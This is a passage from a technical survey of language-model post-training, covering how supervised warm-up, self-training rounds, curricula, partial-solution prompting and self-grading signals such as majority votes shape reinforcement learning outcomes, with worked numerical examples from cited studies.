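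The sweep doesn't establish 30% as a general rule. Qwen3-4B already solved 67.4% of the test questions before any training, so the results can't show how much warm-up a policy needs if it solves only 2%. Each question used for warm-up is also removed from reinforcement learning, so the sweep changes the size of both stages at once. At a share of 80%, only 1,500 questions remain for the second stage. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to a loss of diversity, but the smaller second stage could account for some of it. The sweep found a good way to divide a fixed set of questions, but it didn't measure how many demonstrations a model can benefit from.

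Developers also have to choose how many passes to make through the demonstrations. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and tested them on seven maths benchmarks. In most of their experiments, two passes through half of the examples gave better results than one pass through all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning. Eight passes gave higher accuracy than two immediately after fine-tuning, but worse results after reinforcement learning. A little repetition is therefore useful, but a developer who keeps repeating the examples until accuracy after fine-tuning stops rising has probably made too many passes.

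### Why accuracy after fine-tuning misleads

The checkpoint with the highest accuracy after fine-tuning, which teams often pick, may not be the most accurate after reinforcement learning. In one set of experiments with Llama 3 8B, Kang and colleagues found that accuracy after fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in accuracy after reinforcement learning. With a base version of Qwen3-4B, repeated fine-tuning substantially improved accuracy before reinforcement learning but led to lower accuracy afterward.

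The choice of examples can also raise accuracy early but reduce the later gains from reinforcement learning. When Kang and colleagues fine-tuned only on the shortest solutions, accuracy rose quickly because these solutions were already close to what the model would write. These models later gained much less from reinforcement learning than models trained on a random selection.

Reinforcement learning also depends on which correct answers the policy might produce besides its most common one. Repeated fine-tuning can make these alternatives less likely while the most common answer stays correct. Accuracy will then continue to rise even as the policy loses answers it could have learned from.

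Kang and colleagues propose two better predictors. The first is the loss on held-out solutions, which is high when the model gives low probability to correct reasoning it hasn't trained on. They suggest dropping any checkpoint that has both lower accuracy and higher held-out loss than another. The second is pass@k at a large k. The new predictors raised the share of explained variation by as much as 0.5 over accuracy after fine-tuning.

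This seems to conflict with Aphale and Liu's experiment, where pass@64 gave no warning of trouble, but pass@64 was already so high for every version that it had little room to differ. Pass@k is more informative on questions hard enough that the candidates still fail some of them. Held-out loss can also mislead if the held-out solutions come from the same teacher as one candidate's warm-up data, because that candidate will look better partly from having learned the teacher's style.

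### Diversity of solutions

In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that fine-tuning supplies alternative answers and reinforcement learning selects among them. They used models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, sampled 256 answers to each competition problem, separated correct from incorrect, and grouped answers with similar text. Fine-tuned models had more groups of correct answers than the base models but also kept the incorrect groups. Reinforcement learning sharply reduced the number of incorrect groups but also removed some correct ones.

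A model that answers correctly more often produces more correct answers to sort, so the number of correct groups may rise even if the model has learned no new method. The second finding is more secure because this effect can't explain why the number fell after reinforcement learning, when accuracy had improved. Matsutani and colleagues compared published models from different developers, whose training data differed in many ways. They also grouped answers by overlapping strings of characters, so answers that used the same method in different words could land in different groups. Still, the results fit the AlphaGo team's observation that a network trained on human games gave the search a more useful range of moves.

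Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter*, deliberately varied the diversity of the warm-up data. They rewrote worked solutions using rules that preserve the result, such as replacing a(b + c) with ab + ac, and checked each rewritten derivation with a symbolic solver. They compared this data with the benchmark's own solutions, with paraphrases by a stronger model, and with correct solutions that the fine-tuned model had generated. They then applied the same reinforcement learning in each case. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on the GSM8K word problems, with accuracy in percent.

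| Warm-up solutions | Diversity score | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own | 0.113 | 55.88 | 76.87 |
| Model's own correct answers | 0.082 | 55.66 | 74.37 |
| Paraphrases | 0.032 | 62.29 | 74.52 |
| Rewritten steps | 0.120 | 61.71 | 76.95 |

Fine-tuning on the paraphrases gave the highest accuracy, more than six points above fine-tuning on the benchmark's own solutions. After reinforcement learning, however, the model that started from the paraphrases was more than two points less accurate than the one that started from the benchmark's solutions. Warm-up on the model's own correct answers gave the lowest accuracy after reinforcement learning on GSM8K for all three models Liu and colleagues tested. Filtering by final answer had removed wrong answers, but the remaining answers followed methods the model already used.

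The evidence for the rewritten solutions themselves is weaker. In the table, they beat the benchmark's own solutions by only one question out of 1,319. Liu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.87 between diversity and final accuracy on GSM8K, but this is based on only four kinds of warm-up per model. On FOLIO, a test of formal logic, the correlation was 0.67, with clear exceptions. For example, Qwen2.5-3B showed almost no diversity in its reasoning after fine-tuning on bare labels, yet it ranked second once reinforcement learning was complete.

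More variation isn't always better. Liu and colleagues got the highest accuracy with at most five solutions per question, and accuracy fell when they allowed 20. One model had a very high diversity score because it switched between short answers and long restatements of the question. A developer should therefore measure diversity only among correct answers, and read some of them to check that the methods differ.

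### Making the reasoning checkable

Warm-up data also affects whether people can check how the model reached an answer. R1-Zero's mixed-language reasoning could earn full reward because the reward depended only on the answer and format. Readable demonstrations taught DeepSeek-R1 to reason in a form people could follow. Guo and colleagues also added a reward for staying in one language during the first reinforcement learning stage, which slightly reduced performance. A correctness check alone would not have kept the reasoning readable as training continued.

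A regular format also lets a program compare individual steps. In one chemistry example from SPEAR, the teacher and the student both concluded that a molecule has 11 carbon atoms. The teacher's last step added a carbon unit, but the student wrote that the reagent "removes" one. A checker that looked only at the final answer would reward both solutions equally, but the SPEAR score penalised the student's step. The score also wrongly penalises valid solutions that take a different route.

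Warm-up data meant to teach checkable reasoning needs more than correct answers. Liu and colleagues used a solver to verify the rewritten derivations, but a language model then turned them into prose and could have introduced new mistakes. Even sound prose is limited evidence of how the model reached its answer.

### Repairing flawed demonstrations

For hard tasks, a developer may not have a reliable teacher. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, simulated this with small language models and people under time pressure, who wrote flawed demonstrations and compared answers unreliably. Fine-tuning on the demonstrations still helped somewhat. The researchers then studied how best to use the comparisons after fine-tuning.

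Iterative label refinement uses a weak supervisor's comparisons to repair the demonstrations. The developer splits the data in two and fine-tunes a separate model on each half. Each model then writes new answers to the questions in the other half, because it might just repeat memorised answers to the questions it was trained on. The supervisor compares each new answer with the existing demonstration, and the new answer replaces the demonstration if the supervisor prefers it. The developer then fine-tunes the original model on the revised data and repeats the process.

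Replacing demonstrations with new answers that the supervisor prefers can improve the data even when the supervisor is often wrong. Suppose 60% of the demonstrations and 60% of the new answers are correct, with independent errors. In 24% of cases only the new answer is correct, and in another 24% only the old one is. If the supervisor picks the correct answer in 70% of these cases, the replacements fix 16.8% of the data and spoil 7.2%, which raises the share of correct demonstrations from 60% to 69.6%.

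The gain depends on the quality of the new answers. If only 40% of them are correct, the same supervisor fixes 11.2% of the data and spoils 10.8%, so the share of correct data barely changes. Errors that the models and the demonstrations share are worse, because neither option is correct and comparing them cannot help.

Ye and colleagues compared label refinement with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which uses the same kind of comparisons to train the model directly. DPO makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. When supervision was unreliable, DPO did not improve on fine-tuning alone, while label refinement did better on maths, coding and safe instruction-following.

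With a weak penalty, DPO can over-fit the supervisor's mistaken preferences, while a strong penalty keeps the model close to one that learned from flawed demonstrations. Label refinement avoids this trade-off because it uses comparisons only to decide which answer stays in the data. It also retrains from the original model each time, so errors in discarded demonstrations no longer affect the model. This result concerns weak supervisors and DPO in particular. Where a reliable checker exists, it can filter the demonstrations directly.

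### Comparing candidates before the full run

A developer should include the raw model among the candidates, since Kang and colleagues found cases where any gain from fine-tuning disappeared after reinforcement learning. The other candidates can differ in the source of their demonstrations and the number of passes, with a checkpoint saved after each pass. Before fine-tuning begins, the developer should set aside separate sets of questions for reinforcement learning and evaluation.

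The developer can first compare the candidates by sampling alone. Each candidate's answers to the reserved reinforcement learning questions show how many groups would be mixed. On the evaluation questions, the developer can compare pass@k at the planned group size and at a larger k, along with held-out loss and the number of distinct correct methods. The developer can drop any candidate that does worse than another on all of these measures. If every candidate has almost no mixed groups, the developer needs easier questions, different demonstrations, or hints during training.

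Two or three remaining candidates can then go through a short pilot of reinforcement learning with identical settings. Kang and colleagues warn that the model that improves fastest at first may not finish highest, so the pilot is more useful for rejecting candidates than for ranking them. Warning signs include a rapid fall in entropy, a shrinking share of mixed groups, and training reward that rises while accuracy on the evaluation questions does not. Very short pilots can miss these problems; for example, a few dozen steps might not have revealed the collapse of Aphale and Liu's longest-trained version. If two candidates still look equal, the one with fewer passes of fine-tuning is safer because it is less likely to have lost alternatives that reinforcement learning could use.

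## Training in rounds when answers can be checked

Filtered fine-tuning is the simplest way to run the loop with an outside checker. In each round, the current policy answers n questions, the checker accepts or rejects each answer, and supervised fine-tuning on the accepted answers produces the next policy.

A policy that answers each of 2,400 questions once yields about 240 correct answers to train on if its accuracy is 10%, and about 960 if it is 40%. Gains can therefore build on one another, but so can losses, because a round that lowers accuracy leaves less data for the next.

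The filter also changes the mix of questions in the training set. Suppose the policy solves one question half the time and another 5% of the time. With one sampled answer per question, the easier question is ten times as likely to enter the training set. If the developer samples up to 16 answers to each question and keeps the first correct one, the easier question almost always enters and the harder one enters 56% of the time. Sampling more answers per question therefore mostly adds data on questions the policy rarely solves.

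### A guarantee that depends on the start

In *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, Liu and colleagues formalize this feedback. They prove that, with high probability, the policy's accuracy after a round is at least a minimum that depends on its accuracy before the round.

The proof assumes that the checker makes no mistakes. It also assumes that training picks the policy that best fits the accepted answers from a finite set, Π, and that one policy in the set would reproduce those answers exactly. Finally, accuracy must be spread fairly evenly over the questions. For all but a small fraction γ of them, the policy's success rate on each question must be at least c times its average accuracy, where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

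Two policies with the same pass@1 of 10% can differ on the last assumption. If a policy solves every question 10% of the time, γ can be zero. If it always solves a tenth of the questions and never solves the rest, γ is at least 0.9, and the guarantee can't exceed the policy's existing 10%.

Let x be the accuracy before the round. The n questions yield about nx accepted answers, and the error from fitting a limited sample shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nx). Dividing by c allows for the questions that the filter leaves under-represented. The guaranteed accuracy after the round is

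$$F(x)=1-\gamma-\frac{1}{c}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n\,(x-\epsilon)}}$$

where |Π| is the number of policies in the set and δ is the accepted risk that the fit is worse than this. The small margin ε covers rounds in which unusually few answers pass the filter. If γ and ε are close to zero, the formula simplifies to

$$F(x)=1-\frac{a}{\sqrt{x}}$$

and the single constant a shrinks as the number of questions grows. Feeding each result back into F gives the guarantee for the following round.

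| a | Starting accuracy | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 | none | none |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.05 | none | none |

With a = 0.2, F has two fixed points, at accuracies of about 0.044 and 0.77. If the policy starts between them, the guaranteed accuracy rises towards 0.77. If it starts below 0.044, it supplies too little data and the guarantee falls to zero. If it starts above 0.77, the guarantee falls towards 0.77, because n questions yield at most n accepted answers, which always leaves some fitting error.

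Between the fixed points, the starting value affects how many rounds the policy needs but not the final value. A policy that starts at 0.05 is guaranteed to reach 0.11 after one round, so it is about one round behind a policy that starts at 0.10. Near the lower fixed point, a difference of one percentage point determines whether there is any guarantee.

Both fixed points depend on the number of questions, n. Since a is proportional to 1/√n, dividing n by 2.25 raises a from 0.2 to 0.3. The lower fixed point then rises to about 0.115, which is why the start at 0.10 fails in the last row. If n is instead divided by more than about 3.7, a rises above 0.385, the fixed points disappear, and the guarantee falls from every start.

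All these values are lower bounds. A policy at 0.90 may well stay there or improve, and a policy at 0.04 may escape, but the theory doesn't guarantee either outcome.

A developer also can't easily calculate a for a real model. If c is 0.5, δ is 5% and Π contains a million policies, the guarantee for a = 0.2 takes about 3,400 questions. But even a small add-on with a million 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 16 million possible settings. If we count every setting as a separate policy, the same guarantee takes more than two billion questions. Liu and colleagues argue that the effective number of policies is much smaller, especially for strong models, because fine-tuning changes them along relatively few dimensions. They also found gains in experiments with far fewer questions, so the theory is more useful for showing how these quantities are related than for calculating how many questions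 a developer needs.

### Six models on two sets of problems

Liu and colleagues ran three rounds of training with six models on GSM8K and on easy school-maths problems from DeepMind Mathematics, such as rounding numbers and finding greatest common divisors. The table gives pass@1 in percent.

| Model | GSM8K, start | GSM8K, end | DeepMind Mathematics, start | DeepMind Mathematics, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
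| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.96 | 2.68 | 18.89 | 36.09 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.07 | 5.61 | 37.00 | 54.44 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.39 | 13.62 | 55.89 | 70.42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.12 | 20.19 | 74.00 | 82.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.52 | 30.67 | 85.11 | 92.78 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.59 | 43.77 | 97.89 | 96.69 |

The results fit the predicted pattern of gains in the middle and none at the extremes. Llama-3.2-1B made no progress when it started at 3% accuracy but nearly doubled its accuracy when it started at 19%. Its decline on GSM8K amounts to about four of the 1,319 test questions, which could easily be chance. At the other extreme, Qwen3-32B had almost nothing left to learn on DeepMind Mathematics. Its accuracy fell to 95.67% after the first round and then partly recovered.

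The GSM8K scores are surprisingly low for these models. Qwen3-8B started at 27.5%, although Song and colleagues measured 76.4% for an older Qwen model of similar size. The scores are low because Liu and colleagues told the models to give only the final answer and not to show any steps (the prompt is in their appendix).

The experiment therefore tested mental arithmetic, and the accepted answers contained no reasoning to learn from. Writing out the steps can help a great deal. In STaR, GPT-J reached 89.5% on sums by training on its own written working, while a model trained on 10,000 answers without working reached 76.3%. The small GSM8K gains are probably a poor guide to what filtered fine-tuning can do when models can write out their reasoning.

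Similar amounts of accepted data can also lead to very different gains. In the first round, Llama-3.2-1B had about 71 accepted answers on GSM8K (2.96% of 2,400 questions) and about 76 on DeepMind Mathematics (18.89% of 400). After training on them, its accuracy rose by 0.6 points on GSM8K and 16.3 points on DeepMind Mathematics. Some tasks need fewer examples than others. More of the GSM8K answers may also have been lucky guesses, which would teach the model nothing about how to solve other problems.

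Within one task, more data did help. Qwen3-8B lost 4.1 points on GSM8K over three rounds of 600 questions, gained 0.6 points with 1,200 per round, and gained 3.2 points with 2,400. Allowing up to four attempts at each of the 2,400 questions raised the gain to 4.0 points, and allowing up to 16 raised it to 5.3 points. With 600 questions, the first round lowered accuracy from 27.5% to 21.6%, even though every answer in the training set was correct.

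To vary difficulty more precisely, Liu and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B find the length of the shortest path between two points in a network. Starting accuracy ranged from 6% to 78% across versions of the task. The model tended to get worse on the easiest versions. It became unstable on the hardest, and sometimes stopped getting any paths of a particular length right. Part of this instability may come from the training settings. Each round ran for at least 50 steps with eight examples per step, so a model with only 40 accepted answers would have trained on each one ten times.

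### Ordering questions from easy to hard

A policy that solves one question in a thousand will get only two or three accepted answers from 2,400 questions. The developer then needs another source of information, and the one that takes the least work is often a set of easier questions to train on first.

Liu and colleagues compared two ways of using 1,000 questions per round over three rounds. The baseline drew equally from easy, medium and hard questions in every round. The staged version used only easy questions in the first round, medium in the second and hard in the third. They also tried partial staging. At 80% staging, for example, about 87% of the first-round questions are easy and the rest come equally from the other two levels. They ran the comparison with Qwen3-8B on separate topics from DeepMind Mathematics and tested each final model on all three levels. The table shows selected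 differences from the baseline in percentage points.

| Topic | 80% staging | Full staging |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting several numbers | +17.1 | +10.6 |
| Multiplying and dividing several numbers | +12.3 | +10.5 |
| Least common multiple | +1.0 | +2.7 |
| Place value | −0.4 | −3.1 |
| Nearest integer root | −4.4 | −6.6 |

Full staging did worse than the equal mixture on four of the ten topics that Liu and colleagues report. On nine of the ten, some form of partial staging did better than full staging. The last round of full staging contains only hard questions, so the model may lose some of its earlier skill, and including even a few easy questions could help preserve it. The ten topics make ordering look more important than it generally is, because they exclude topics where the levels were too similar or where staging changed the result by less than a point.

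Ordering questions by difficulty fails if the steps between levels are too large, because success on easy questions then does little to improve accuracy on the next level, and the second round begins with almost no accepted answers. If the levels are nearly the same, the order makes no difference. In the shortest-path experiments, ordering helped most when accuracy on the easiest level was roughly 1.15 to 1.45 times accuracy on the next. For starting accuracies between 35% and 55%, it began to beat the mixture at around 2,000 to 3,000 questions per round.

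Those starts are far from zero, so they are weak evidence about tasks that the policy almost never solves. GPT-J's progress from short sums to longer ones is better evidence, but addition is an unusually favourable case. A longer sum repeats the same operation as a shorter one, and a developer can generate sums of every length in between, whereas few other tasks can be made harder in such small steps.

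### Reasoning backwards from a known answer

Ordinary filtering uses a known answer only to accept or reject what the policy has written. When the model fails a question, STaR also gives it the answer as a hint and has it write reasoning that leads there, a step called rationalization. Zelikman and colleagues added this step after observing that their loop stopped improving once the model stopped solving new training questions.

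Putting the correct answer in the prompt can save a lot of sampling. A model that solves a question with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average to find a correct solution by itself. If the prompt includes the answer from the answer key, the model may find a correct solution on the first attempt by working backwards.

The weakness is that the model sees the answer before it writes the reasoning, so the reasoning may leave out the steps that would have led to that answer. In one of the worked examples in the STaR prompt, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out. The reasoning given is that the answer should be where groceries go before checkout, and that a grocery cart "makes the most sense". A model could write much the same about a fruit basket, another of the options.

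The filter gives little protection when the model has a hint, because the model can copy the right answer after almost any reasoning. A right answer is then much weaker evidence for the reasoning before it than it would be without a hint.

Hints also do little when the model can't connect the answer to the question. On sums, the correct total shows the model every digit its working has to produce. But a number such as 42 gives almost no clue to the steps of a word problem, which may be why hints contributed so few training examples there.

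### Starting from part of a rare success

If a policy solves a problem once in several thousand attempts, that solution contains a sequence of useful steps. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose PrefixRL, a method that starts new training attempts from the opening part of such solutions.

Researchers selected 1,000 difficult maths problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B had failed in all 512 attempts. This model had already learned to write long reasoning from another model's examples. They kept sampling from it until it had solved each problem once, then cut each solution off at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, which gave 3,000 partial solutions. During reinforcement learning, the model completed these partial solutions and attempted the 1,000 original problems from the beginning.

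Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the policy gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If it starts with the first 18 steps in place, it will succeed one time in four. After learning the last two steps, it can practise from step 16, then from earlier steps until it starts at the beginning. Setlur and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, ordinary reinforcement learning needs exponentially more samples as solutions get longer, while PrefixRL avoids this growth.

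Real solutions are less regular. On the five problems that Setlur and colleagues plotted, accuracy stayed near zero until the given part of the solution included a key idea, then rose sharply.

The given part of the solution serves only as context, and the method doesn't train the model to reproduce it. Even so, when Setlur and colleagues trained a model only on problems with partial solutions supplied, it got better at the original problems. The improvement must have spread through the model's shared weights.

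The model also did more than copy the given steps. On one problem, more than half of the partial solutions referred to the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and the model initially used it in about 90% of its completions. During training, the model used that theorem less and began to favour an approach based on Dirichlet's theorem that had appeared in under 2% of completions. It made the same change when it attempted the problem from the beginning.

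The strongest alternative was to fine-tune on the same rare solutions and then apply reinforcement learning. With the same total computation, PrefixRL's final accuracy on the original training problems was more than 45 percentage points higher. It matched the alternative's accuracy with half the computation, even when Setlur and colleagues included the computation used to find the solutions. Its pass@1 was also higher on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems that neither method had trained on. Fine-tuning on the rare solutions had sharply reduced entropy, as too much warm-up does.

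PrefixRL gets the missing information from extensive search and a checker that recognises correct solutions. Another model can do the searching, and solutions from Qwen3-4B worked about as well for training Llama as Llama's own. But some model has to solve each problem at least once. If the success rate is one in 100,000, finding a solution to each of 1,000 problems takes about 100 million attempts.

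The cut also shouldn't come too late in the solution. If the model has only the last few steps left to write, it gets little practice at the decisions that made the problem hard. When Setlur and colleagues trained only on very long prefixes, accuracy on the original problems took much longer to improve, though it did rise after 800 training steps.

The context must be relevant too. In one test, training the model on a problem with the complete solution to a related problem in its prompt gave a pass@4 of 63%, compared with 18% for training on the same problem alone. An unrelated solution gave no such benefit. This test used only three problems, so it's weak evidence about how closely related the context needs to be.

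### Worked examples that disappear from the prompt

A developer may have no solution to a particular problem but several solutions to similar ones. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) puts two worked examples at the start of some training prompts. Half of the prompts include them at first, and this share falls steadily to zero by the end of training, so the model has to learn to manage without them. Leaving them out of half the prompts from the beginning also makes the model less likely to depend on them.

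On a word-sorting task, Qwen2.5-3B was correct 1.3% of the time without examples in the prompt and 8.7% with them. This raises the chance of at least one correct answer in a group of eight from 10% to 52%, so reinforcement learning has a correct answer to reward much more often. After training with examples, the model was correct 75.7% of the time without them, compared with 53.3% after ordinary GRPO.

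When Agashe and colleagues used the method with GRPO, it improved both models' average results on all five kinds of puzzle. Several gains were only one or two percentage points, on tests of 100 problems averaged over three runs, so the method may make no real difference on some puzzles.

The effect was clearer on Q, a programming language for financial databases that appears in relatively little public code. The starting model had trained on Q but solved none of the test problems. Ordinary GRPO raised its success rate to 5.0%, and the worked examples raised it to 26.3%. Ordinary GRPO produced more programs with valid syntax, 89.1% against 80.9%, but far fewer of them solved the problem. The reward gave partial credit for each test a program passed, so the model could start learning before it had fully solved any problem.

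The examples bring in information from outside the policy. For the puzzles, a program supplied the answers and GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, wrote the reasoning. For Q, Agashe and colleagues used 50 verified programs and chose examples on the same topic as the training problem. So the policy's gains come partly from someone else's solutions, although it is never trained to copy them.

A higher initial success rate can't explain every gain. On ARC-1D, where the model has to infer a rule that transforms a row of numbers, the examples lowered Qwen's accuracy from 4.7% to 2.0% before training. Yet Qwen reached 30.7% after training with the examples, compared with 26.0% after training without them. Perhaps the examples changed how the model approached the task in a way that helped only later.

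The method can also lower accuracy. Agashe and colleagues repeated the puzzle experiments with RLOO, another reinforcement learning algorithm. The examples raised accuracy on word sorting from 20.3% to 67.3%, but lowered it from 10.3% to 8.0% on ARC-1D and from 8.7% to 1.7% on matrix manipulation. Agashe and colleagues think the examples have to match the structure of the task. Using too many examples can also hurt. With GRPO on ARC-1D, putting examples in every prompt at the start of training led to a final accuracy of 23%, lower than with no examples.

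### Learning from failed attempts

Some checkers return more than pass or fail. When a program fails, the checker can also return an error message or the input that the program handled wrongly. In principle, a policy that never succeeds could learn from this feedback.

Self-Distillation Policy Optization (SDPO) tries to do this by using one model as both student and teacher. The student writes an answer. A copy of the model then reads that answer with extra information, either a successful answer to the same question or the feedback on the failed attempt. The copy calculates its own probabilities for each next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards these. This gives the student guidance at every token instead of one reward for the whole answer.

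The extra information has to improve the teacher's predictions, and raw feedback often doesn't. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation*, tested this on a programming task that a four-billion-parameter Qwen model almost always failed. The model had to write a program, in an unfamiliar language, that accepts a row of coloured symbols if it contains a given pattern. After training with a version of SDPO, the model solved 0.57% of the test problems. Its programs passed 38% of the individual test cases, so many of them were partly right, but the teacher couldn't turn the feedback into a full correction.

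Zhang and colleagues then had the model explain each failure in writing before acting as the teacher. The model also kept a list of lessons for later problems and dropped those that seemed to mislead it. With these additions, its success rate rose to 35.8%, and it solved 65.9% of the problems at least once in four attempts.

The comparison puts SDPO at a disadvantage, because each question got only one attempt per update, so the teacher never saw another attempt that had succeeded. On a financial labelling task where successes were more common, SDPO did much better with eight attempts. Extra attempts would have helped less on the harder task, because at a success rate of 0.5%, eight attempts would include a correct answer only 4% of the time.

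The missing information comes from running the programs. On the project page, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that they wrote detailed feedback for every kind of failure so that the model could work out the cause. A maths checker that returns only "wrong" would give the model much less information to work from. The method also relies on the model to diagnose its own mistakes, and a bad diagnosis would produce bad guidance for every token.

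### When the checker is wrong

Liu and colleagues assume a perfect checker and leave noisy ones to future work. The ideal update for filtered fine-tuning still shows which errors are likely to matter. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts a fraction e of wrong answers and wrongly rejects a fraction f of correct ones, with a new random error each time. One round then changes the odds of a correct answer to

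$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-f}{e}$$

If both error rates are 2%, each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 49. A policy that starts with 0.1% of its answers correct would reach 4.7% after one round, 71% after two and 99% after three. More than 95% of the training data in the first round is wrong, but the share of correct answers still rises. This calculation assumes unlimited samples and perfect fitting. With real batches, the few correct answers in the first round could easily disappear.

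Consistent errors don't fade in this way. Suppose a weak set of unit tests always accepts one particular wrong program, which the policy writes 1% of the time, and the policy writes a correct program 0.1% of the time. If the tests reject everything else, only one in eleven accepted programs is correct. Later rounds preserve the ratio between accepted programs, so the correct share stays at one in eleven, even though accuracy measured by the tests would be 100%.

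Wrong reasoning that reaches a right answer has the same effect. Suppose 5% of a policy's attempts reach the right answer by sound reasoning and another 15% by faulty reasoning. If the checker tests only the final answer, ideal filtering raises measured accuracy from 20% to 100%, but only a quarter of the solutions are sound. On new questions, the faulty reasoning may not give the right answer.

A correct answer is more likely to be a lucky guess when the policy rarely solves the problem. If the answer is a whole number between 0 and 999, a blind guess is right one time in a thousand. If a policy finds a sound solution once in 5,000 attempts and guesses the rest of the time, about five in six of its correct answers are guesses. PrefixRL would then usually build its practice problems from the beginning of a failed argument. A developer can detect this by measuring how often the policy succeeds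 from the partial solution, because real progress should raise the success rate and a failed argument usually won't.

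## Training in rounds when the policy grades itself

Many tasks have no answer key, unit tests or proof assistant. A developer can still run the loop by letting the policy grade its own answers, but then the starting policy affects the outcome both by supplying the answers and by determining which of them count as good.

### What the usual signals reward

A majority vote rewards every attempt that ends in the most common final answer, even if the reasoning differs between attempts. It suits tasks with a short final answer.

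Sequence probability is the probability that the policy assigns to the full text of a solution. It can favour a different answer from the vote. Suppose a policy reaches the correct total, 42, half the time, through 500 differently worded solutions with a probability of 0.1% each. It also has a stock solution that ends in 36 and has a probability of 2%. 42 wins the vote, but the stock solution has the highest sequence probability. Each extra token also lowers the probability, so this signal favours short solutions.

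The policy can also score answers itself, using a second prompt. This works for essays and advice, where voting fails because no two answers match. Whether the scores favour better answers depends on the generation-verification gap. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how self-rewarding language models use such scores over several rounds. The model writes several answers to each prompt and scores them, and a method such as DPO trains it on the resulting preferences. The updated model then writes and scores the answers in the next round.

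A judge better than chance can still lead training to the wrong answer. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 5% and the judge accepts it 80% of the time. One wrong answer has a probability of 10% and the judge always accepts it. The judge accepts the remaining wrong answers a third of the time. With unlimited samples and perfect fitting, the correct share rises to 9% after one round and 16% after three, because filtering removes the obvious errors first. Further rounds favor the wrong answer that the judge always accepts, and the correct share falls back to 5% by the tenth round.

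DICE, a self-rewarding method from 2024, starts from a model that DPO has already trained on human preferences. It scores each new answer by how much more likely the trained model is to produce it than the reference policy is. Later rounds mix the original human comparisons with the model's own, which limits how far the policy can drift from what people preferred, though the old comparisons don't directly cover new kinds of answers.

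### A vote over 100 questions

For example, a policy's most common answer might be right on 70 of 100 questions. On those 70, it gives the correct answer with probability 0.60. On the other 30, it gives the correct answer with probability 0.25 and one wrong answer with probability 0.50. Its starting accuracy is 0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.25, or 49.5%.

With enough samples, the vote on each question goes to the policy's most common answer, and training moves probability towards that answer. The table shows the policy at the start, when each answer's probability has moved halfway to its final value, and at the end. Agreement is the average share of attempts that match the vote.

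| | Start | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer's probability on the 70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Correct answer's probability on the 30 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 49.5% | 59.8% | 70% |
| Agreement | 57% | 78.5% | 100% |
| Pass@16 | 99.7% | 96.5% | 70% |

Accuracy rises by more than 20 points without any outside information because the policy already preferred the right answer on most questions. But on the other 30 questions, the policy stops producing the correct answer, which a checker could initially have found among 16 samples 99% of the time.

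*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves the same result for a single question. Rewarding the policy for matching its most probable answer drives that answer's probability to 1, whether or not it is correct.

Accuracy is therefore limited to the share of questions on which the starting policy's most common answer is right. If that answer were right on 30 questions instead of 70, with the same probabilities, training would lower accuracy from 35.5% to 30%. A developer can estimate the limit before training by checking how often the policy's most common answer is right on a small set of questions with known answers.

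This calculation treats each question separately. In a neural network, training on the 70 questions could also make the correct answer the most common one on some of the other 30, raising accuracy above 70%. Later experiments show that this effect of training on one question on the answers to others can also make results much worse.

### Sharpening towards the top answer

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, give a general account of training on such signals. They call it sharpening, because it concentrates the policy's probability on the answers it already scores highest. Their theory uses sequence probability as the score. The target is the top answer, the single complete answer to which the starting policy gives the highest probability:

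$$y^*(x)=\arg\max_y \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$$

A policy may need training to produce the answer to which it already assigns the highest probability, because finding the most probable text can be intractable even though computing the probability of a given text is easy. Picking the most probable token at each step doesn't always find it. Suppose one opening word has a probability of 0.6 and leads to ten equally likely continuations, so each complete text has a probability of 0.06. If another opening word has a probability of 0.4 and only one continuation, that text has a probability of 0.4, but the step-by-step method misses it because it picks the first opening.

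Once the top answer has more than half of the probability, that method does find it, because no rival opening can then account for half or more of the remaining probability at any step. Huang and colleagues therefore count a question as a success when training raises the top answer's probability above one half.

Their simplest method draws N answers to each question, keeps the one with the highest probability, and fine-tunes on it. This can work only if the top answer turns up among the N. If its probability is p, that takes 1/p draws on average. The average of this number over all questions is the coverage coefficient:

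$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

A few hard questions can dominate this average. If the top answer has a probability of one half on 99 questions and one in a million on the last, the coefficient is about 10,000.

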